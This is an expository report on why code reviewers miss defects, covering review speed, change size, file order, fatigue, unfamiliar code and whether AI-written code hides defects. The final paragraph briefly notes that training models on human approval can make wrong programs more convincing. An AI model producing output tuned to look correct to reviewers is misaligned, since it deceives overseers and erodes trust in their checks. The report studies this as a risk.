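Records of review speed can also mislead because finding defects slows people down. Suppose two reviewers each need 30 minutes to read 300 lines. One finds nothing, so the recorded speed is 600 lines an hour. The other finds six defects and spends five minutes writing up each one, so the review takes an hour and the recorded speed is 300 lines an hour. The second reviewer looks slower, but both read at the same speed. This could have strengthened the link between slower reviews and finding more defects at Cisco, where the tool recorded all the time people spent on a review.

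None of these researchers assigned reading speeds at random, which would have settled whether speed affects detection. Kemerer and Paulk come closest to isolating the effect, and their result makes it likely that reviewers miss more defects when they hurry. It does not show that 200 lines an hour is a threshold, and an able reader at 300 may well find more defects than a weaker one at 150.

### Large and scattered changes

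Size may also affect detection independently of reading speed, because larger changes tend to involve more parts of a system. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones. The reviewers performed significantly better on the small change, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. But the changes contained different code, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult each one was to review.

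In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared real reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system with more than 41 million lines of code. To find reviews that caught a defect, they searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, then checked the results by hand and kept 516. For the missed defects, they started with 239 security defects that developers had later fixed and traced them back to the changes that introduced them, using a version of the SZZ algorithm and manual checks. This gave them 374 reviews that had approved the defective code.

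The researchers collected the catches and the misses by different methods, and the ratio between them depends on how hard they searched for each. So 516 out of 890, or 58 percent, is not the share of security defects that reviewers caught. The researchers could still compare the circumstances in which reviewers caught and missed defects.

The strongest predictor was the number of directories the change touched. Each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching the defect (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) by 0.76. If a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of catching a defect in a change to one directory, and each added directory has the same effect, the chance falls to about 20 percent when the change touches six.

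The study can't separate the effect of how scattered a change is from the effect of its size. The number of directories was so closely correlated with the numbers of files and changed lines that Paul and colleagues kept only directories in their model, as a stand-in for all three.

The kind of defect made a large difference too.

| Kind of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
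|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects that show up within a few lines and to miss those that require wider context or running the program. A reviewer needs only one line to recognise a dangerous function, such as one that copies text without checking that it will fit. But the reviewer may have to follow a resource through much more of the code to see that the program uses it after releasing it.

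The contrast is probably exaggerated. The search terms included "strcpy", a dangerous function, and "leak", a common word for failing to release a resource, so it was easy to find cases where reviewers had caught these kinds of defects. And if a reviewer misses a dangerous function that never causes trouble, nobody files a security report, so it isn't counted as a miss. The model also didn't include the kind of defect, which may explain part of the effect of directories. If defects that need wide context to spot are more common in changes that touch many directories, reviewers will miss more defects in those changes even when they read them just as carefully.

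Paul and colleagues found that reviews that took longer were slightly more likely to catch a security defect. They measured the time from the start of the review until someone merged or abandoned the change. A review that catches a defect stays open while the author fixes it, so this result is not evidence about reading speed.

### Attention within one review

A reviewer's attention may also decline during a single review. Psychologists call it a vigilance decrement when people watching for something rare get worse at noticing it over time. A related effect, attention decrement, is the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence. Code review tools could cause this, because most list the changed files in alphabetical order and reviewers tend to start at the top.

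In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues began by analysing 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. They found that files near the top of the list received more comments. The correlation was weak, at −0.20 on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but it remained after they accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed defects, because a reviewer who sees the same problem in five files may mention it only in the first.

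For their experiment, the researchers wrote a change of five Java files, each between 44 and 63 lines long, and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. One was a corner case, a mistake at the edge of a rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program replace the correct shipping cost for the United Kingdom with a wrong one. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the corner case first and the missing break last, or the other way round. They kept the two files similar in length and avoided links between them.

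Participants reviewed the change online as they normally would, without knowing that it contained seeded defects. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 106 finished it and met the researchers' standard for a serious attempt, and 72 of those said they were software developers.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
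| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position had a significant effect on the corner case but not on the missing break. It may still have affected the missing break, because the difference was in the same direction and, with about 50 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone had one defect in the first file and the other in the last, so the files can also be compared within each person's review. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

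Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner case were 64 percent lower when its file came last. The chance of finding it fell from 61 to 36 percent, a relative drop of about 41 percent. The experiment established no effect for the missing break. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) therefore misstate the result in *Breaking the Alphabet* when they write that developers were 64 percent less likely to detect defects in the last file.

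The whole change was under 280 lines, within Smart Bear's limit of 400. Keeping to that limit evidently doesn't guarantee that reviewers check every file with equal care.

The experiment can't show whether people paid less attention to the last file or just gave it less time. On average, the first file was on their screens for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, or 29 percent less. Tired people may cut their reading short, but so may rested people who want to finish. To separate attention from time, researchers would have to fix the time people spend on each file and vary only the order. The experiment also provides little evidence about the supposed decline after an hour, because it tested a file's position in a short change, not how long people had been reviewing.

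The reviewers mostly did not notice the effect. When Fregnan and colleagues asked them whether position had influenced their ability to find each defect, about three-quarters said no.

Developers are more worried about file order when asked in general terms. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, most with long experience, who had worked on 182 open-source projects. Only 10.2 percent thought alphabetical order was best, while 57.6 percent said it makes them switch context more, interrupts their reasoning and adds to fatigue. In addition, 63.9 percent were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether anyone missed more bugs. People with complaints about file order may also have been more likely to respond. Reviewers don't always follow the order, either. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 23,000 pull requests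 in which the comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6 percent.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first, or that authors could tell reviewers where to start. This would help if the important defects are in those files, but some other file would then come last. When a change has two reviewers, an easy precaution would be to have them start at opposite ends of the file list, so that they don't neglect the same files.

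Authors' explanations may also affect how closely reviewers read the code. In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for reviewers beforehand, and these reviews found very few defects. Smart Bear thought that authors might catch their own mistakes while preparing the notes, or that the notes might lull reviewers into checking only what the author points out. After reading 300 annotated reviews, the company settled on the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley found the second more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which the study does not report. The disputes show that some reviewers stayed alert, but reviewers may still have missed defects they would have caught without the notes.

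### Overload across weeks

Reviewers can also have too many reviews to do week after week, a problem that a short break won't solve. This is different from losing concentration towards the end of one review. Experiments provide some direct evidence that detection declines within a review, although they don't separate the effects of time and attention. The claim that overload makes reviewers miss more defects is an inference from other work.

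The Chromium OS study comes closest to providing evidence on fatigue. The more reviews a person had done, the less likely they were to catch a security defect. Each earlier review multiplied the odds of catching one by 0.99. If that effect was constant, 100 more reviews would lower the odds by somewhere between 40 and 80 percent, depending on the exact value before rounding.

Paul and colleagues suggest "review fatigue" as one explanation and advise managers not to overburden people with reviews. But they counted all the reviews a person had ever taken part in on the project, which doesn't measure recent workload. Someone with 1,000 reviews over eight years might have had few in the past month. The researchers also suggest that people who review a lot may have less time for each change, and that ordinary reviewing may not teach the skills needed to spot security defects. It's also possible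 that projects send their riskiest changes to their most experienced reviewers, who would then miss more because they face harder defects.

Decision fatigue is another proposed reason that overloaded reviewers might miss defects. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, describe it as a state in which people who have made many decisions in a short time become inattentive, impulsive and inclined to put things off. They assume that this happens to reviewers who have too many requests or who work at a low point of the day. They propose remedies including a cap on the number of reviews and a calendar for scheduling them. With eight people, they tested how easy it was to use prototypes of several other aids, such as a guided tour of the change and a form for writing comments. They left the psychological effects for future work, so the tests provide no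 evidence that decision fatigue makes reviewers miss defects or that the remedies would help.

Review tools record who reviewed what and when. Researchers could use those records to compare the same person's misses in busy and quiet weeks, which would control for most differences in skill and experience. They would still have to account for the amount of defective code, which may also rise in busy weeks, such as those before a release.

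## Reviewing unfamiliar code and whole codebases

A rested reviewer with a short change and plenty of time can still miss a defect if they don't know what the code should do. They can see what the code does by reading it, but they have to learn what it was meant to do from another source, such as a specification, the author or earlier work on the system.

A check that lets customers buy a product if `age > 18` is correct if the rule is "over 18" but wrong if the rule is "18 or over", and a reviewer can't tell which rule applies from that line alone. Basili and Selby gave their readers a specification to compare with each program, but someone reviewing an ordinary pull request may have only a sentence or two from the author.

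Reviewers can recognise some defects without this knowledge. A program that crashes, or that never closes the files it opens, is wrong whatever its purpose. Reviewing unfamiliar code is therefore still worthwhile, but it will tend to catch general mistakes and miss those that depend on the program's purpose.

### Familiarity with the code

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that the main difficulty reviewers at Microsoft described was understanding the code. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams as they reviewed changes, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They had not planned to ask about understanding, but it kept coming up. Reviewers found it hard to work out why the author had made a change. They also complained about scheduling and lack of time,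 but the researchers could always trace these complaints to the effort of understanding the code.

Questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common type of comment, after suggestions for improving the code. Only 14 percent of comments were about defects, close to the 15 percent that Czerwonka and colleagues later reported for the same company. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Only six were about high-level problems, and five were about security.

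Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers found so few deep defects because they didn't understand the changes well enough. Programmers in the survey rated finding defects as needing more understanding than any other aim of review, well ahead of improving the code. This explanation is plausible, but the comments can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many deep defects there were to find.

In the same survey, 91 percent of the programmers said they take longer to review files they don't know. One reason they gave was that they often have to read far more code than the author changed. The reading speeds in the previous section leave out this extra reading because they count only the code under review. For example, a reviewer who spends an hour on an unfamiliar change of 50 lines may have read 400 lines to understand it.

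The extra time may not make up for unfamiliarity with the code. In the same survey, 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly describing it as deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees said that they look only for obvious bugs outside their own code. These are opinions, and people who know a file well may overrate their own comments on it.

Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies of what reviewers did. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) found that the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as changes touched more files. However, people learn many things besides the code in their first year, and a useful comment need not be about a defect. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) measured defects. They found that many developers reviewed modules they had never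 written any part of, and that modules where more of the reviewers lacked expertise tended to have more defects after release. Inexperienced reviewers may not have caused the whole difference, because modules that few people understand may also be badly written to begin with.

In the Chromium OS study, by contrast, people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a security defect. The two results are compatible because someone who has reviewed 1,000 changes in a codebase that large may never have seen the module they are now reviewing.

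### Defects spread across files

Familiarity should matter most for delocalised defects, which a reviewer can see only by combining information from separate parts of the code. Here is a short example in two files.

```
# accounts.py
def close_account(account):
    # Callers must check that the user owns the account.
    account.delete()

# requests.py
def handle_close_request(user, account):
    close_account(account)
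```

Someone reading `accounts.py` will assume that other code checks who is asking. Someone reading `requests.py` will probably assume that `close_account` does. Neither file does this check, so any user can close anyone's account. If a pull request adds only the code in `requests.py`, the review tool won't display `accounts.py`. The person who wrote that file might spot the problem at once, but a newcomer would have to think to look there.

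The term comes from Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000). They found that many of the defects that were hardest for people to detect in an inspection experiment were delocalised. They connected this with object-oriented programming, which divides a program into many small pieces that call one another. They then developed a reading method for such defects, but according to Baum and colleagues, it made no significant difference to the detection rate.

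Baum and colleagues tested whether finding delocalised defects depends on working memory, the part of memory that holds information while a person is using it. They used the small change and the two larger ones from the experiment in the previous section. The code came from jEdit, a text editor that none of the 50 participants had worked on. It contained 22 defects, six of them delocalised. Afterwards, 45 participants took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums.

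People with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects, but no more of the others. The correlation was modest for delocalised defects (0.24) and near zero for the rest (−0.01). Some people with high scores found few delocalised defects.

In the researchers' statistical model, reviewing for 40 more minutes was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalised defects, as was scoring ten points higher on the 50-point memory test. Forty minutes is a large increase, since the average participant spent about an hour on all three reviews. People with an ordinary memory may be able to compensate by taking longer, but those who took longer may also have been more motivated.

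The averages that Baum and colleagues report make it possible to compare detection rates for the two types of defect.

| Change | Lines shown | Delocalised defects found | Other defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 76% (of 1) | 50% (of 2) |
| Large, change A | 490 | 35% (of 2) | 35% (of 7) |
| Large, change B | 233 | 21% (of 3) | 41% (of 7) |

Delocalised defects were clearly harder to find only in change B. In the small change, where the two relevant pieces of code were close together, more people found the delocalised defect than found the other defects on average. There were so few defects of each type that the researchers' choice of defects could explain much of the pattern.

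The small change and change A contained the same type of delocalised defect, so comparing them avoids part of that problem. Reviewers were about twice as likely to find this type of mistake in the small change, which had 31 lines, as in change A, which had 490. In the small change, one piece of code expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but another piece supplied them in the opposite order, and 38 of the 50 reviewers noticed. Change A contained two mix-ups of this type, which 19 and 16 of the 50 noticed. The comparison is imperfect because the surrounding code was different and everyone reviewed the small change first.

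Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded people's memories or people just put in less effort. If overload were the cause, the increase in size should have hurt people with low memory scores most, but the researchers found no significant sign of this.

The experiment probably understates how hard delocalised defects are to find in a large codebase, because the change itself contained everything participants needed. In real work, the other half of the defect may be in any of several thousand files, and the reviewer has no cue to look for it.

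Farrag measured how often reviewers mention code outside the change, using 92,042 comments on pull requests that coding agents had written in 2,034 GitHub repositories. Of these comments, 6.5 percent named something that already existed elsewhere in the repository, such as a function that the agent could have reused. The odds of such a mention were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would take 6.5 percent to about 8.6 percent. Reviewers also look at other files without mentioning them, and the automated method missed many references, so the true figures are higher. Most of the increase was between small and mid-sized repositories. For repositories with more than about 3,000 code files, the results were too imprecise to show whether the share keeps rising as the codebase grows.

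### When no person wrote the code

Reviewers who don't understand a change can ask its author. At Microsoft, they talked to the author in person 20 to 40 percent of the time, according to Bacchelli and Bird. If a coding agent wrote the change, the nearest equivalent is the person who requested it. That person knows the goal but may not know why the agent chose a particular solution.

The reviewer can ask the agent instead, but unless the agent has a record of its earlier work, it has to infer the reasons from the code, as the reviewer would. A clear explanation of what `handle_close_request` does would not reveal that someone wanted an ownership check.

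Agents could in principle leave better records of intent than people do, because software can save every instruction an agent received and every step it took, whereas a human author's reasoning mostly disappears. Some of the reviewers at Microsoft found human authors' descriptions of changes inadequate. But an agent's log helps only if the reviewer can access it and has time to read it, and the instructions may leave a lot unspecified. For example, "Add a button for closing an account" doesn't specify who may press it. If the agent decides this, the reviewer has no human intention to look up and must decide what the rule should be, which takes knowledge of the product as well as the code.

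The team may also know less about the system as a whole. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) points out that developers used to learn incidentally how a system fitted together, by reading each other's changes. If agents write most of the changes and people only skim them, fewer developers will know enough to review later changes.

In Augment Code's *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026), 119 of 218 respondents (55 percent) were concerned or very concerned about people losing their shared understanding of the system. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a company that uses AI to diagnose faults. The survey found that coding agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Augment Code and Undo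 both sell tools for AI-assisted development, and a survey of concerns can't show how much understanding teams have lost.

The most specific figures come from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports these answers:

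| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| They mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system | 18% |

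Some of the other 74 percent may have been fairly confident, rather than "very confident", that they understood AI-generated code, so their answers don't show that they don't understand it. The 18 percent figure is the most relevant to delocalised defects, but it has no baseline. Reviewers often lacked context when people wrote all the code, and the reported answers don't show how much worse the problem has become. The sponsor also gains if companies doubt their human reviewers.

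Respondents disagreed about who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent named the person who requested the change, who might never have read the code, and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

There are reasons not to exaggerate the difference AI makes. Farrag compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Reviewers of the agents' changes pointed to outside code slightly more often as repositories grew, but the difference was within the range the study's plan had defined as negligible. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from the accounts of developers who often worked on the project, so someone familiar with the code may have been available. Human authors also leave, forget and write poor descriptions. A team that inherits a ten-year-old system from people who have all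 left the company has much the same problem as one that inherits it from agents, although agents can put a team in that position within weeks.

### How long it takes to read a whole codebase

When agents build an entire codebase, the reviewer may have to judge all of it at once, with no earlier changes to learn from. At 300 lines an hour, within Smart Bear's recommended range, 100,000 lines take about 333 hours. Someone who reads for 90 minutes a day, to stay alert, would need 222 days, most of a working year. At 500 lines an hour, it would still take 133 days.

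Ten people could finish in about 22 days by dividing up the files, but then nobody would read the whole system. If they divided the files at random, both halves of a two-file defect would go to the same person only about one time in ten. Keeping related files together would help, but in a large system some related files would still go to different people. A person reading alone would need to remember on day 200 a file that they read on day 10, and somebody may have changed it since.

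Most reviewers will read only part of the code. If a reviewer reads a share *f* of the codebase and finds a share *d* of the defects in that part, then

share of all defects found = *f* × *d*

In 40 hours, a reviewer can read 12,000 of the 100,000 lines, so *f* is 0.12. If the reviewer finds half of the defects there, *d* is 0.5 and the share of all defects found is 6 percent. In a codebase with 500 defects, the reviewer would find 30 and miss 470. Even a perfect reader would miss 440 in the same time, because those defects are in the unread code. At this scale, better concentration would prevent few of the misses.

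The formula assumes that defects are spread evenly and that each lies entirely in one place. If a defect involves two files chosen at random, a reviewer who reads a fraction *f* of the files has about an *f* × *f* chance of reading both. A reviewer who reads half of the files therefore sees both parts of a quarter of such defects, and one who reads 12 percent sees both parts of about 1.4 percent.

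Good reviewers choose files deliberately, perhaps starting with the code for logins and payments, where a defect would do the most harm, and following calls from one file to the next. This should raise the share of serious and delocalised defects they find. But reviewers need some idea of where the risks are, which is harder to get in a codebase that nobody knows. In the LeadDev survey, 68 percent of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

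### Finding one defect and finding them all

A low detection rate can still produce plenty of finds. If a codebase contains *N* defects and the reviewer has the same independent chance, *fd*, of finding each one, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᴺ

chance of finding all of them = (*fd*)ᴺ

The table compares the reviewer who has 40 hours and finds 6 percent of the defects with one who reads every line and finds 90 percent.

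| Defects in the codebase | Chance that the 40-hour reviewer finds at least one | Chance that the thorough reviewer finds all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 35% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With 50 defects, the reviewer who reads an eighth of the code is almost sure to find at least one, but the highly skilled reviewer who reads all of it has only one chance in 200 of finding them all. To have an even chance of finding all 50, a reviewer would need a 98.6 percent chance of detecting each one. With 500 defects, that figure rises to almost 99.9 percent.

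Real defects vary in difficulty, which strengthens both results. For the same average detection rate, a few easy defects make it more likely that the reviewer finds at least one, and a few very hard ones make it less likely that anybody finds every defect. Clustering can make finding at least one less likely, because if all the defects are in two modules, a reviewer who opens neither will find none.

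Finding one defect is therefore weak evidence about how good a large codebase is. The 40-hour reviewer will almost certainly find at least one defect whether the codebase has 50 or 500. The number of defects found is more informative, because the reviewer would expect to find about 3 in the first case and 30 in the second, provided that the defects are equally easy to find in both.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the code has few defects. If the code contained 48 defects, the 40-hour reviewer would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none. So after a week of finding nothing, the reviewer could rule out only a total of about 50 or more with 95 percent confidence. Even that depends on knowing *d*, which a reviewer who doesn't understand the code may greatly overestimate.

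### A compiler written by agents

A C compiler that Anthropic's models wrote in early 2026 is a real codebase of the size in these examples. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini describes how 16 agents worked in parallel on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code in Rust. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families.

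The agents' work cost $20,000. Paying one person $60 an hour to read the result once, at 300 lines an hour, would cost the same.

Carlini relied on automated checks rather than on reading every line. He built a system of tests and feedback for the agents. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes him warning that this system had to be almost perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem. He also used GCC, a long-established compiler, as an oracle, meaning that he assumed its answers were correct. The new compiler passed a large part of GCC's "torture tests", a collection of awkward programs for exposing compiler faults, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler*. Its biggest test was to build large existing programs, including Linux and the database systems SQLite and Postgres.

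These checks are powerful because testers don't need to understand the compiler's code. If Linux doesn't start, they know something is wrong without knowing which of the 100,000 lines caused the failure. Running a whole program also tests how its parts work together, so it can expose delocalised defects that a reader of any one file would miss.

They still left problems, some of which Carlini knew about and could not fix. The blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, quotes one from his list: the compiler cannot produce 16-bit code for x86 processors. Linux needs a little of this code to start up on those machines. The compiler also failed some of the torture tests. The number of further defects is unknown. Linux is an enormous test, but it can expose a fault only in the features of C that it uses, and only if the faulty instructions run and cause visible trouble.

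A compiler is also unusually easy to check. C has a published standard, programmers can compare a new compiler's results with those of existing ones, and they have spent decades collecting difficult test cases. A company that asks agents for a new billing system has no known-correct billing system to compare it with. Someone has to write down what the new system should do, and any rule they forget will also be missing from the tests.

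Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, later published a review of the compiler's code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026). Carlini announced the compiler on 5 February, and Willison linked to the review on 22 February. Reading all 100,000 lines in those 17 days, at 300 lines an hour, would have taken Lattner almost 20 hours a day. His review is good evidence about the design, which an expert can judge from selected parts, but it can't show how many defects are in the rest of the code.

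## Whether defects in AI-written code are harder to see

Most measurements of what reviewers miss come from code that people wrote. Developers often claim that defects in AI-written code are harder to spot, but they may mean that the code has more defects, that it has different ones, or that reviewers treat it differently. Having more defects would not by itself lower the detection rate. If a person's change has 10 defects, an AI system's has 20, and reviewers find half in each, they miss 5 in the first and 10 in the second, although no single defect is harder to see.

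### Whether AI-written code has more defects

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions with versions that three AI models wrote from each function's written description. The researchers then ran static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The table shows the share of functions in which an analyser reported at least one problem.

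| Language | Type of problem | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | General | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Python | Security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | General | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java | Security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | General | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| C | Security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

For general problems, the ranking changes from one language to another. For security problems, all three models did worse than people did in Python and Java. The results in C were close, and Qwen's low figure is partly due to broken code that the analyser could not parse.

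An average over the models can be misleading. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier report on the same Python and Java functions, found that the three models averaged about 22,000 more defective Java functions than people. DeepSeek accounts for the whole excess, as the other two models averaged about 7,000 fewer than people.

The comparison also depends on whether problems are counted per function or per line, because the models' functions were only about half as long as people's. In C, people's functions had about 0.8 general problems each and OpenAI's had about 0.7, but per thousand lines, there were roughly 30 problems in people's code and 47 in OpenAI's.

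Many of these problems are not functional defects. Nearly half of the general problems in people's Python came from one rule against using parts of a class that its author marked as internal, which developers often break on purpose. The analysers also can't check whether a function behaves as described, and the researchers did not test this. The researchers think the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. Analysers mostly check the code that is there, so these omissions can make a function look cleaner.

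The models are also old. The OpenAI model for Python and Java was a version of GPT-3.5 from April 2023. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026 and no longer the newest model, on 600 tasks. Its code had 933 general problems, about the same as the 947 in code written by people. But it had security problems in 30 percent of the tasks, compared with 23 percent for people, and the gap was widest in Python. The researchers had picked these tasks because older models did badly on them, so the comparison may be biased against any newer model that shares their weaknesses.

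CodeRabbit found more issues in AI-assisted code than in human code, but it sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about AI-written code. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, the company examined 470 pull requests with automated tools. It found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 that AI had helped to write and 6.45 in the 150 that it treated as human work. The AI group could have more issues per pull request just because its changes were larger. But some of the "human" changes may have involved AI, which would hide part of a real difference. The severity ratings also look inflated, since they give the average human pull request 2.4 critical issues.

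There is fairly good evidence that Python and Java code written by older models has more security flaws than human-written code. These counts can't show whether current models make more functional defects than people, because an analyser can't recognise most functional defects.

### Whether the defects are different

The models and the people made different mistakes. In Java, people's most common problem was overly complicated logic, while leftover debugging output was among the most common problems for every model. Function inputs that are never used made up 8 percent of the general problems in C code written by people and 12 to 32 percent in C code written by the models. The security problems also differed.

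| Number of security problems | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: an attacker could run system commands | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Java: the program writes private information to a log | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| C: the program could write past the end of a block of memory | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| C: the result depends on which of two operations happens first | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

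Code written by Opus 4.8 still partly fit this profile. Its code for 200 Python tasks had 26 problems of the system-command type, compared with 8 in people's code. Its code for 200 C tasks had 18 of the timing problems in the last row, compared with 9 in people's code.

But different defects are not necessarily harder to see. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers tended to catch defects that show up within a few lines and to miss those that need wider context. If that pattern holds here, reviewers should easily spot leftover debugging output or a password in the code, because each appears on a single line. Timing problems should be much harder to find, because reviewers have to imagine two things happening at once. The system-command problems should fall in between, because the risky line is visible but the reviewer may have to trace where its text comes from.

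The change in defects could still make review harder for people who look for the mistakes that human programmers usually make. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers to worry less about complexity in AI-written code and more about missing checks, unhandled cases and insecure settings. The advice is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it on reviewers.

### Code that looks right

Static analysers can warn reviewers about problems with a recognisable pattern. AI-written code may contain defects with no visible warning signs, which would be more worrying.

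Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI-written code looks correct even when it is faulty. People make mistakes for many reasons, including slips, overconfidence and misapplied rules, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. But a language model generates the most probable next piece of text, so its mistakes tend to look like the code that would normally appear there, without the clumsiness that might make a reviewer suspicious.

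He adds that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain even familiar devices such as can openers. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it to make progress, but a reviewer can approve an AI's change that has passed its automated tests while wrongly believing that they understand it. A reviewer could also approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague probably had to understand the change to write it.

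The function below shows how a plausible defect might escape notice. It should divide a bill, in cents, into equal monthly payments.

```
def monthly_payments(total_cents, months):
    """Split a bill into equal monthly payments."""
    if months <= 0:
        raise ValueError("months must be positive")
    payment = round(total_cents / months)
    return [payment] * months
```

The function has clear names, a description and a check for bad input. But if a customer owes 1,000 cents over three months, it sets three payments of 333 cents, which total one cent too little. If the customer owes 2,000 cents, it sets three payments of 667 cents, which total one cent too much. A test with 1,200 cents over twelve months would pass. Here is the same function in a rougher form.

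```
def split2(t, n):
    # not sure this is right??
    if n<=0: raise ValueError("bad n")
    x=round(t/n)
    return [x]*n
```

The two versions behave identically, apart from the wording of the error message. A reviewer would probably try some numbers in the rough one, but the tidy one gives the impression that its author has already thought about unusual cases. A static analyser is unlikely to catch the defect in either, because it has no rule that the payments should add up to the bill.

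The example shows how Spinellis could be right, but it isn't evidence that he is. A careful programmer could easily have written the tidy version, and AI-written code is not always tidy. CodeRabbit's tools reported more than three times as many readability issues in the AI group's pull requests as in the human group's, and nearly twice as many inconsistent names. If those figures are correct, AI-written changes have more surface flaws than human-written ones.

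Surface flaws help reviewers only if they tend to occur where the defects are. Improta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this by measuring how predictable each function's structure was, given other code by the same author. In code written by people, less predictable functions had slightly more general problems for their length, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. In Python written by DeepSeek and Qwen, more predictable functions had more problems, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.14. This fits the idea that odd-looking code is a less useful warning sign when a model wrote it. But the correlations are weak, the OpenAI models followed the human pattern, and many of the problems were unused inputs and similar clutter rather than wrong logic.

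Confirming the argument would take an experiment on reviewers. Researchers could collect programs that people and models wrote for the same tasks, and test them thoroughly to establish which were defective. They would match the programs by length and type of defect, remove any sign of who wrote them, and assign them to reviewers at random. A lower detection rate for the AI-written programs would show that their defects are harder to see. To learn whether polish is the reason, they could also compare detection rates for rough and tidy versions of the same defective program, like the pair above. They would need to include correct programs too, since a reviewer who objects to everything will appear to detect every defect.

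The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers really found 50 percent of the defects in human code and 40 percent in AI code, it would need about 390 independent judgments of each kind of code to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Predicting likely text might not be the only cause of such a gap. Training models on people's approval can also make wrong programs more convincing, as a later section explains.

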